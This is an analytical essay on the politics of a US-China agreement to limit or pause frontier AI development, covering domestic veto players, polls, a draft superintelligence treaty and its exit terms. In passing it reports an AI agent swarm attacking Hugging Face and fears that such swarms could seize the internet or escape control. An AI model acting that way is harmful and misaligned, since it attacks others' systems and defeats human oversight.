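The Chinese foreign ministry also rejected calls to slow down. On September 12 Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged slower development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two days later the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, and called for "open and inclusive" development. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) does not quote him on whether AI is advancing too fast. He attacked the way Americans were raising the subject and left China some room to discuss it in other terms.

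Xi has used such terms himself. In a speech in Shanghai in July, which the state news agency published as *Full text* (2026), he said that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control" and set up systems for early warning and emergencies. He also urged them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", by which Chinese officials usually mean American export controls. Most of the speech was about spreading AI through the economy and helping poorer countries use it. In Shenzhen, Xi again asked Trump to coordinate on keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

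The most detailed Chinese warning came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs the country's main civilian intelligence agency. His article, published the day after Amodei's essay, listed six principal risks. Rao (2026) highlighted one of them, the threat to China's political regime, in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Chen was most worried about "hostile forces" using fake images, invented rumours and automated accounts to turn Chinese people against each other or the state. He wrote that this could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security" (Bloomberg, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*, 2026).

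He also named two American models that are good at finding software weaknesses, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, as grave risks to China's critical infrastructure. His remedies included making China self-sufficient in advanced chips. Shorouk News' *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر*, an Egyptian report based on Agence France-Presse, observes that he did not mention a threat to humanity or a need to slow down. But he wanted China to quickly build a system for preventing and controlling AI risks, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) adds that the technology was outpacing existing laws.

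The Chinese government takes AI's dangers seriously, but the dangers Chen describes are mostly things an enemy might do with AI. A government that fears foreign hackers and propagandists has a reason to build stronger AI of its own. Only a fear of losing control gives it a reason to limit its own AI development. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, does list loss of control among the risks and makes preventing it one of its principles. But the framework has much less political weight than an article by the minister of state security.

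Chinese research is moving in the same direction. The research group Concordia AI found that the number of monthly Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, and that official concern had shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) concludes that China already takes the risks seriously and that the challenge is to persuade its officials that safety is not a pretext. This probably overstates how seriously China takes the risks. The number of papers shows what researchers are studying, and it may have grown partly because Chinese scientists are publishing more about AI in general. Companies have been slower to follow, since only five of China's ten leading developers reported any safety test results with a release over the previous year.

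### Each side's suspicions

Many people in Beijing think American talk of safety is a way to hold China back. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, wrote that Amodei's essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Before the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that talks about AI safety could become another attempt to contain China's rise. Chen warned that countries with an advantage in AI might invoke national security to control technology and "monopolize" industry standards.

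They have some evidence for this. Amodei asked for a global slowdown that would need China's cooperation, and in the same essay he asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger". Someone can sincerely fear both superintelligence and China, so the export controls don't prove that the warning is false. But a Chinese official reading the essay would see that Amodei was asking China to slow down and stay in second place. In the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

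Suspicion makes American warnings less informative. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that advanced AI would escape control. The official also thinks there is a 90 percent chance that American companies would warn about the danger if it were real, and an 80 percent chance that they would do so even if it weren't, to justify export controls. Hearing the warning should then raise the official's estimate only to about 33 percent. If the official put the chance of a false warning at only 20 percent, the same warning would raise the estimate to about 66 percent. Evidence from Chinese scientists doesn't have this problem, which may be the best reason to care about the growth in Chinese safety research.

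The usual suspicion in Washington is that China would use a pause to catch up. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the United States has the advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. Trump estimates the lead at no less than a year and perhaps two, longer than Epoch AI's average of seven months. A longer lead would give Washington more time to detect a breach and respond, but would also make it feel it was giving up more.

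A few days before Amodei's essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. Distillation means training a model on a better model's answers, which gives it some of the better model's abilities at much lower cost. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use the technique, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Americans who believe the agencies see China as a rival that takes what it can, and would expect it to take advantage of a promise to pause.

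Each government's precautions confirm the other's fears. The United States restricts chip exports because it fears that China will catch up. China sees the restrictions as proof that the United States wants to contain it and puts more effort into making its own chips, which Americans can take as proof that China intends to win. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thorbecke quotes, expects leaders who can't see what the other side is doing about safety to "understandably assume the worst". Thorbecke suggests keeping safety talks separate from bargaining over tariffs and chips. That would stop either side from demanding trade concessions in return for safety promises, but it might also remove the inducements that a reluctant government needs.

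### Two games at once

"China thinks" and "America wants" are shorthand for a position that several people with different interests have agreed on, or that one of them has imposed. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a deal has to be acceptable at both levels. Leaders bargain with each other at one level, and at the other each leader bargains with people at home who can block the deal, such as legislators, ministries, the armed forces or an important industry.

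A country's win-set, in Putnam's term, is the set of agreements that its domestic players would accept. Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose the United States and China have settled everything in an AI treaty except how many short-notice inspections a year each must accept. They can reach a deal only if domestic players in both countries would accept the same number.

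- The American president would accept 10 or more.
- Enough senators to block a treaty insist on at least 20.
- The Chinese leader would accept up to 25.
- China's security ministry can block anything above 15.

The two leaders could agree between themselves on any number from 10 to 25, but no number satisfies all four parties. If the ministry would accept up to 22, all four could agree on 20, 21 or 22.

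A narrow win-set can help a negotiator. In the second case, the American president can truthfully say that the Senate won't accept 15 inspections, and so get at least 20, even though he would have settled for 10. Putnam took this idea from Thomas Schelling, who had studied how people gain by limiting their own options. The idea also implies that a leader whom nobody at home can overrule bargains from a weaker position, because everyone knows he could concede. But if both sides' win-sets are narrow, as in the first case, these domestic limits leave them with no deal.

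Belief in the danger also affects the size of the win-set. People at home compare a deal with what they expect to happen without one, so a senator who expects an uncontrolled race to end in disaster will accept weaker inspections than one who expects it to end in American victory. Negotiators can also widen a win-set by offering a reluctant group something it values or changing the terms that trouble it. In the example, the ministry might accept many more inspections if inspectors read power meters instead of interviewing engineers.

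Putnam distinguished a government that breaks a promise on purpose from one that can't get its promise accepted at home. He called the second case involuntary defection. Other countries may find it hard to tell the difference. A Chinese negotiator who watched the Senate reject an AI treaty might conclude that Washington had never meant to keep it.

### Who could block a deal?

In the United States, the president's support matters most, because only the president can send a treaty to the Senate. Trump's opposition would be enough to stop a moratorium while he is in office. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and they are expected to gain new powers over budgets, hearings and subpoenas, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). They could use these powers to investigate AI companies or attach conditions to spending, but they can't negotiate with China.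 They also couldn't pass a law over Trump's veto without a two-thirds majority in both houses.

To join a treaty, a US president needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate has rejected treaties that most of its members supported. In March 1920 it voted 49 to 35 for the Treaty of Versailles, which would have taken the United States into the League of Nations, but that was seven votes short. Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, a second arms agreement with the Soviet Union, in 1979, but asked the Senate to postpone its vote after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. The vote never took place, although both countries largely kept to the treaty's limits for several years. An AI treaty could likewise fail because of an unrelated crisis over Taiwan.

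Presidents can make international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. Congress approved the five-year freeze on missile launchers in SALT I by ordinary majorities in both houses. A president can also make a political commitment without Congress, as Barack Obama did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, but Trump abandoned that deal three years later. A president could easily set up a hotline with China through such a commitment. A limit on training compute would probably require Congress to pass a law binding private companies, and the Chinese government might insist on congressional approval because of what happened to the Iran deal.

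China's rulers face far fewer formal obstacles. The standing committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, but it follows the Communist Party's lead. Trump told an interviewer that in China what Xi says goes. This is roughly true of signing a treaty but less so of carrying one out, because officials who had to admit inspectors might also have to close projects their careers depended on.

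The Party's interest in its own survival could help or harm an agreement. Tegmark argues that Party leaders who thought superintelligence might escape their control would have an unusually strong motive to stop it. But if they thought AI could help them watch and persuade a billion people, they might want more of it. Chen's article supports both readings, since it treats AI as a threat to the regime when enemies use it and calls for more Chinese technology in response.

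Security services have unusual influence over both governments because they advise on whether a deal is safe. Chen's ministry would have to judge the risk from foreign inspectors, and it already accuses foreign intelligence agencies of using AI to collect state secrets. American agencies would tell the Senate whether they could detect a Chinese breach. In 1999, doubts about whether the CIA could detect very small Russian nuclear tests helped opponents of the test-ban treaty. Agencies on both sides also know that people are more likely to blame them for approving a deal that the other side breaks than for a deal that never happens.

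### Companies and their employees

The heads of three leading American AI developers said publicly in September that development should slow down. In an essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) reports that he feared such a swarm might be able to seize control of the whole internet within a year. He proposed putting independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating safety standards between the leading developers, and more international cooperation. He did not propose a complete halt, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Altman said that no American competitive pressure "should justify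 recklessness", and that companies would need the government's help with international coordination.

Employees made a similar appeal in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* reports that more than 1,000 people who work at AI companies have called for more government regulation. They are a small part of the industry's workforce, but they include the kind of people who would be needed for a secret project and could expose it. Their views are also easier to separate from corporate strategy than their employers' views are, although many own shares in the companies.

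The administration was suspicious. Vice President JD Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them, and compared it to "a Trojan horse". *The New Republic* took him to mean that large firms might want rules that disadvantage smaller competitors. The *Global Times* had accused Amodei of trying to hold back China, so supporters of both governments dismissed the same essay by pointing to Amodei's interests. Both accusations could be partly true, since Anthropic would gain from export controls and from rules that kept out new competitors. But a slowdown would also cost Anthropic money, which makes the proposal more credible.

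On September 29 the White House reached a voluntary accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). SMARTmania notes that it sets no penalty for violations. The accord suggests that big developers can accept some outside scrutiny, which any serious verification would require, but an auditor hired by the company is much easier to accept than an inspector from Beijing. The accord also shows that the restraint the president supported that autumn took the form of company promises to Washington, which did not involve China.

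Chip makers have more to lose from a slowdown than the developers who proposed it, because companies that trained fewer large models would buy fewer chips. NDTV Profit reported that shares in Micron, Intel, AMD and SanDisk fell by up to 7 percent after the call for slower development. Nvidia has lobbied for years against strict controls on chip sales to China, while Anthropic wants tighter ones. An agreement that relaxed export controls in return for a Chinese promise might therefore please Nvidia and anger Anthropic, and a cap on computing power could please Anthropic and anger Nvidia. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected new chip curbs and political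 changes in Washington to test relations between the two countries.

Investors can put pressure on politicians of both parties. On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq share index fell by 5.5 percent, its steepest one-day fall since April 2025. Vesti.bg's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки*, a Bulgarian report, links the fall to fears that Democrats would tighten AI rules. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is only rough evidence. But a president who signed a moratorium would have to expect a much larger fall, and many Americans keep their retirement savings in shares.

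### What the public thinks

Public opinion matters most where voters can remove the people who decide. The larger surveys with published samples date from 2024 and 2025, so they don't measure how the incidents of 2026 changed people's minds. Gallup ran one in the United States with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded. The Future of Life Institute commissioned another American survey, and Andrea Miotti's ControlAI commissioned a British one from the polling company YouGov. The comparisons between countries come from the *AI Monitor* (2024) by the polling company Ipsos, a 2025 poll by the public relations firm Edelman, and the Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025).

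| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable; 5% as quickly as possible |
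| YouGov for ControlAI, 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should the law ban the development of AI that is smarter than humans? | 60% in favour |
| Ipsos, 2024 | 23,685 adults in 32 countries, online | Do AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks? | Agree: China 83%, United States 39% |
| Edelman, 2025 | About 5,000 people in five countries | Do you trust AI? | Yes: China 87%, United States 32% |
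| Pew, 2025 | 28,333 adults in 25 countries, not including China | Are you more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | More concerned: about half in the United States, 16% in South Korea, median 34% |

American polls by different organisations, using different questions, all found that most people would give up some speed for safety. Two of the sponsors, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, campaign against superintelligence, and it is hard to oppose waiting until something is "proven safe". Gallup asked people to weigh safety against speed, but not whether they would accept falling behind China. Trump argues that they shouldn't, so a treaty's opponents would make sure voters considered that question.

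The gap between China and the United States is large in both surveys that cover them, and each survey used the same question for all respondents. However, Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the population, and such people may well be keener on new technology. Chinese respondents may also be wary of criticising something their government promotes. More importantly, the questions were about AI in general or AI products, which people probably took to mean things like chatbots and translation apps. Someone can trust a translation app and still want a ban on superintelligence, so the Chinese figures can't be compared with the American or British figures on superhuman AI. They do suggest that Xi would face little public pressure to slow ordinary AI.

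Pew also found that, across the 25 countries, a median of 53 percent of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Governments elsewhere might therefore find it easier to win public support for an agreement if it did not look like a private deal between the United States and China.

Even strong opinions may not decide votes. By September 2026 AI had become a liability for Trump, because many voters opposed new data centres and worried about jobs and their children's education. These are reasons to restrict AI, but a voter who objects to a data centre because of its electricity use might be satisfied if the company built it in another state or country. The midterm defeat was not clearly about AI either. Trump blamed the war with Iran, petrol prices and weak candidates, among other things. None of these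 surveys measured how many voters would remember a senator's vote on an AI treaty at the next election, which a senator would want to know before deciding how to vote.

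## Who would gain and who would lose from a limit or a moratorium?

Even if the American and Chinese leaders both feared superintelligence and could win domestic approval for a treaty, they would still have to agree on its terms. The American leader would prefer a limit that kept the United States ahead, while the Chinese leader would prefer one that let China catch up. The sixth premise is that there are terms every necessary party would accept.

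### A lasting deal is easier to enforce and harder to reach

In simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma, each state has only one way to cooperate. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects that there are always many ways to write a treaty, so states have to bargain over which one to adopt before they can enforce it. He therefore models cooperation in two stages. In the first, each state can accept the other's terms or hold out for better ones. The second, in which they carry out the treaty they chose, is a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

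A treaty that will last for decades is easier to enforce, because a state that cheats stands to lose decades of benefits. But the states will also have to live with its terms for decades, which gives each of them a reason to hold out for better ones.

In an invented example, a state would gain 1 unit of benefit a year from better treaty terms and loses 4 units for each year without a treaty. If the treaty will last three years, the state can gain at most 3 units by holding out for a year, so it should sign. If the treaty will last 20 years, better terms are worth 20 units, and waiting a year makes sense if there is more than a 20 percent chance that the other side will give in. The other side can make the same calculation, so both may wait.

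Each side also has to guess the worst terms the other would accept, which encourages bluffing. A state that lost only 1 from each year of delay could wait much longer than one that lost 4. A government may therefore get better terms by seeming unafraid of AI, even if it is privately very afraid. Trump's remark that the danger is a hoax and Beijing's complaint about fear-mongering may both be sincere, but such statements could also help each government in a negotiation.

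Holding out for better terms is less attractive to a state that fears catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe reduced a state's expected payoff by 15 for each year of racing, the state would need a 75 percent chance of winning those terms to justify a year's delay. Fearon's problem is therefore worst when governments are worried enough to negotiate but not enough to settle quickly.

### The draft superintelligence treaty

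The most detailed proposal for a moratorium is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Aaron Scher and three colleagues published it in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. Its main terms are:

1. Training: nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or use more than 10²³ FLOP to improve an old one. Any run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.
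2. Chips: within 120 days, members move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities, where inspectors monitor their use. Inspectors also track new chips from the factory.
3. Research: members ban or control work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips.
4. Enforcement: members start with measures such as sanctions, but may go on to sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities, including those of countries that never signed.
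5. Government: an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, makes decisions by consensus.

The training limit is one-twentieth of the 2×10²⁵ FLOP that Belfield estimates it took to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous. Companies could keep running their existing models, so people would not lose the AI services they use now.

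The research ban is there because developers have been reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability about threefold each year. If that continued, then in just over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in about a week, could produce what takes 10²⁴ today. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the limit last. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers and a new approach to AI would be much harder to find.

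They acknowledge that the treaty would also forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets, and hurt both the industry and financial markets. They say that the political will for it "does not exist today", and that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt. They suggest building up to the treaty in stages, beginning with declarations and exchanges of information, and expect leaders to find the will once they understand the danger. That expectation, like Tegmark's similar claim, is hard to test.

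| Party | What it would give up under the draft | What it would get | What it would probably dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The chance to extend its lead | An end to Chinese frontier training, and a veto | Chip sales to China |
| China | The chance to catch up, and some secrecy | Easier access to chips, and a veto equal to America's | Access to chipmaking machines |
| Chip suppliers | Sales of better designs, and customers outside the treaty | Continued sales to members | Caps on production |
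| States without frontier AI | Freedom to train medium-sized models without foreign approval | Protection, and chips under inspection | Seats on the Council |

### How large is the American lead?

The United States would lose more from a limit or a moratorium if it is far ahead. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have lagged American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government agency that tests models, judged China's DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. The Decoder reports that the agency thought the gap was widening, but that DeepSeek had claimed its model roughly matched much newer American ones.

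Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, found that the gap was narrowing. It estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. That estimate covered only cyber tasks, so the two agencies could both be right. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks by itself. However, the gap was expected to grow to as much as nine months by late November.

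Stanford University's annual AI Index said the performance gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). That figure is compatible with a lag of some months, but an American who relied on it would think there was little lead left to lose.

The gap in computing power is much larger, at roughly 16 to 1 in America's favour according to 80,000 Hours. A moratorium would make this gap more important, because the country with more chips could still run more copies of models once they stopped improving.

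### What the leader and the follower would lose

Who loses from a limit depends partly on how high it is set. If it is slightly higher than anything the United States has trained, American companies soon reach it and have to wait while China catches up. A country seven months behind would catch up in about seven months if it kept up its pace.

The draft's limit is far below what both countries have already done, so it would freeze the gap between their models. American companies could keep selling models that Chinese companies would never be allowed to match. China would have reason to think the treaty made it permanently inferior, while American critics would see it as giving up a race their country was winning. Both complaints would be partly justified, because the United States would keep its current lead but lose the chance to extend it.

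China might mind a limit on new frontier models less than Americans would expect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and public services, and are not aiming for AGI. If he is right, such a limit would hinder their plans less than a limit on using AI. They would still need good models and enough chips to run them. Chan adds that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence.

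Chip suppliers would lose sales whichever country did better. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues would let production continue because AI chips have many beneficial uses and inspectors could monitor the chips, but the Council could cap output. The ban on better designs would probably hurt Nvidia most, since many customers replace working chips to get faster ones. TSMC would still have other business, such as making chips for phones.

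The draft also requires both Council members to approve every sale of machines for making AI chips. The United States could block ASML from selling to a factory in Shanghai, and China could block a sale to a factory in Arizona. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, would lose the revenue from any blocked sale and would have no vote.

### Ways to make the terms more even

A treaty could compensate those who lose from it. Belfield imagines an international AI agency that would check compliance and also promote research, access and benefit-sharing, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for peaceful nuclear power. Under a moratorium, American companies could promise to supply their existing models to every member at a fair price. This would partly compensate China for not being able to train its own models, though its government is unlikely to want to depend on an American supplier.

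Promises to share future benefits are less convincing if the benefits include superintelligence, because a state with a decisive military advantage could break its promise and nobody could enforce it. Benefit-sharing is therefore more likely to persuade a state to join a moratorium than to accept losing a race.

The United States could also relax its export controls. Under the draft, members would normally get permission to buy AI chips from each other, as long as inspectors could monitor the chips. China would get access to chips it wants, which would bring Nvidia more customers. But more chips would also make it easier for China to break the agreement. If its present chips would need 16 months to complete a forbidden training run, four times as many could complete it in four months.

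Scher and colleagues mention some ways to reduce this danger but leave them out of the treaty text. Members could keep important data centres in third countries that could seize them, or install switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips. The order of events also matters, because whoever acted first would take the early risk, whether America by selling the chips or China by accepting inspections. The Baruch Plan failed partly over this kind of sequencing problem.

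A limit could instead change over time. China might get a few years to train models as good as America's before the same ceiling applied to both, much as poorer countries got ten extra years under the Montreal Protocol. The United States would give up its lead in exchange for the limit. A fixed ratio would protect the lead but might not last. In 1922 Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of Britain's or America's, and many Japanese came to see this as an insult. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

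Regular reviews would lower the stakes of the first negotiation. In Fearon's terms, they shorten the time a state has to live with a bad deal before it can try for a better one. This makes an agreement easier to sign, but also harder to enforce, because states have less assurance that it will last.

### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the United States and China build advanced AI together. They start from the fact that a model is software, so the country in the lead could give its rival a copy at almost no cost. If both always had the best model, neither could use it to dominate the other. But each would suspect the other of keeping its best model and sharing a weaker one.

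They therefore want the two governments to merge a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The governments would give the joint laboratory so much money, talent and computing power that nobody could beat it. It would make one model and adapt it separately to each country's political values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models about equally, since a copy is of little use to a country that can't run it.

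It would be very hard to persuade the US government to accept an equal split of computing power. If the United States has 16 units and China has one, an equal split would give each 8.5. The United States would have to hand over 7.5 units, nearly half of its total, or let China buy new chips until the two countries had the same amount.

The laboratory also doesn't remove the need for checks, because either government could take the shared model home and improve it in secret, starting from the best model in the world. Goldstein and Salib think cooperation would let researchers be more careful about loss of control, because neither country would fear falling behind. That is plausible, but the laboratory has to stay ahead of every competitor, which limits how careful it can be. Scher and colleagues would allow a global project only at the end of a moratorium, after researchers had learned to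 control such systems.

### States without frontier AI

Other countries could suffer from superintelligence they had no part in building. They want protection from accidents such as the breach of Australia's health portal. They also want access to useful AI and a say in the rules.

The draft treaty gives members other than the United States and China some protection and access but very little say. Suppose a group of Brazilian hospitals wanted to train a medical model with 10²³ FLOP. They would have to show officials all their code and data, then wait for an American and a Chinese inspector to approve the run. The treaty's director-general could exempt medical projects, but either the United States or China could overrule the exemption. Amendments would take effect once those two countries agreed, even if every other member objected.

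Scher and colleagues defend the Council's small size by arguing that it allows quick action, and they expect the Council to admit other states with power or particular influence over AI. India has spent decades objecting to unequal nuclear treaties and may want a seat before it signs. Beijing would not accept Taiwan signing as a state, so the draft suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound by the rules and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

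The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which makes much of the specialised memory in AI chips, could try to force the leading AI countries to negotiate by threatening to cut off supplies. In principle, this could slow frontier AI everywhere. But China already can't buy the most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML, so the threat would fall mainly on the United States, which protects all three countries and controls technology that their companies need. Each of the three would also lose a great deal of money and might worry that another would give in first.

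A coalition would probably have more influence over an agreement that the leading powers already wanted. It could offer neutral inspectors, or sites for data centres that neither power trusted the other to host. In return for joining, it could insist on votes and fair access to AI. Its members could more easily sign a moratorium among themselves, but states that were not going to build superintelligence anyway would give up little by signing.

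Belfield describes another option for American allies, a frontier AI project led by the United States in which allies and companies would work together at secure sites. The allies would get better access to AI than most treaties would give them, and perhaps more influence. He leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase, so a powerful bloc would form before China received an offer.

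### If a capable state stays out

Scher and colleagues think that a moratorium between only the United States and China might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. That is longer than the six months they expect from a pause by the United States alone, but much shorter than the decades they think may be necessary. A state that stayed out would avoid the burdens of the treaty and might end up in the lead.

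Most states would need imported chips to take that opportunity. The draft would normally stop members from selling AI chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders, and members could also refuse to rent them computing power. These restrictions, like Belfield's plan to sell advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections, would put little pressure on a country that already has a large stock of chips or can make its own.

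The last resort is force, and members would promise not to treat an attack on a superintelligence project as aggression. A state outside the treaty would have made no such promise, so bombing a data centre in Russia, for example, might start the kind of war that the treaty was meant to help prevent. The draft's defenders can say that states already attack weapons programmes they fear, and that clear rules would make such attacks less surprising. The draft also forbids using an attack as a pretext for regime change or seizing land. But the Council would judge only afterwards whether an attack was justified, and because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

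### How would an agreement end?

A moratorium meant to buy time has to end eventually, unless the signatories want to give up superintelligence forever. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which Lennart Finke published in July 2026, reviews eight treaty regimes for guidance, including those on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them sets conditions for ending the treaty once its purpose has been achieved. They mostly explain how a member can leave early.

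This makes sense for a ban on biological weapons, since nobody expects them to become safe. An AI agreement needs some other test. Scher and colleagues suggest several, including a record of solving control problems over many years and expert consensus that the solutions would work on superintelligence.

Finke points out that the most accurate tests are usually the hardest to check. Everyone can tell when five years have passed, but that doesn't mean AI has become safer. Experts could judge safety directly, but governments might disagree with them or with each other. A period without AI accidents could be a compromise, but the limits themselves might have prevented the accidents. Somebody who wanted the limits to stay could also cause an accident on purpose.

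He recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. A member could leave earlier if extraordinary events threatened its interests.

| | The 2025 draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | Four months |
| What happens to a leaver's chips | It gives up or disables all large groups of them | It keeps them |
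| If members can't agree on relaxing the limits | The limits stay | The agreement ends unless members extend it |

The last row would matter a great deal in negotiations. Under the draft, a government that liked the existing limits could keep them by refusing every change, while under Finke's proposal, a government that wanted to race again could wait for the limits to expire. Companies could also prepare for the end date by buying chips and lobbying against renewal. A known end date also weakens the threat of future punishment, as it does in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

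Finke bases the four-month notice period on the danger that an outsider obtains enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and begins to build a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members would need to be free to resume within that time to stay ahead. He says he would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

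The same short notice period would help a member that wanted to race its partners. If China gave notice, the United States might have time to restart because of its lead of several months, provided its companies had kept staff and equipment ready. If the United States gave notice, China would have four months to prepare for a race in which it was already behind. A longer period would protect China better but make it harder for both countries to respond to an outsider.

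The draft avoids some of this problem by requiring any country that leaves to surrender its chips, but a great power that had decided to leave would have little reason to obey. Other members could then threaten to attack its data centres, which would be a dangerous way to hold the United States or China to a treaty.

### Objections to a moratorium

Goldstein and Salib call AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because a country that stops developing AI may lose new medicines and a great deal of wealth, whereas one that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools. Supporters of a moratorium reply that doctors and scientists could keep using existing models and build specialised ones, and that the world could still have superintelligence later.

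Whether the delay is worthwhile depends partly on whose benefits count. If safe superintelligence brought the same benefits every year for 1,000 years, a ten-year delay would forfeit 1 percent of the total. The delay would then be justified if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. But a 70-year-old with cancer might die during those ten years and receive none of the benefits. Governments answer mostly to people alive today, so they may consider delay much more harmful than this calculation suggests.

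Another objection is that it is too early to stop, because today's AI is not superintelligent and nobody knows when the danger will begin. Scher and colleagues reply that this uncertainty is a reason to stop early. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains one, which is much harder. This is a good argument for stopping before the danger point, but it doesn't show that that point is close to 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies have trained dozens of models above that level without a catastrophe, so the draft may require giving up more than is necessary.

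Some researchers hope that a short pause would be enough because AI could help work out how to control later AI systems. Scher and colleagues respond that an AI capable enough to help may already be out of control, and that one too weak to be dangerous may not be useful for this work. They accept that the plan might work but consider it an irresponsible gamble. Their own plan relies on people making progress on the control problem while governments ban much of the research on more capable AI, so it could take a long time to succeed.

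A moratorium could also entrench those who already have power. At home, governments would gain new authority to watch researchers and inspect data centres. Scher and colleagues reply that a race is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. They add that legal limits and shared control could prevent abuse of the inspections. Their argument is persuasive if the alternative is an unregulated race, but less so if governments could make AI safer with ordinary regulation, which would require much less surveillance.

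Companies with the best existing models would benefit too, since no newcomer could legally train a better one. Governments could respond by regulating these companies' prices or making them share their models. It would be harder to limit the power of the United States and China, which would control the Council that decided when the moratorium ended. Both might come to like a world in which nobody else could build advanced AI without their permission, and they could keep the limits long after the danger had passed.

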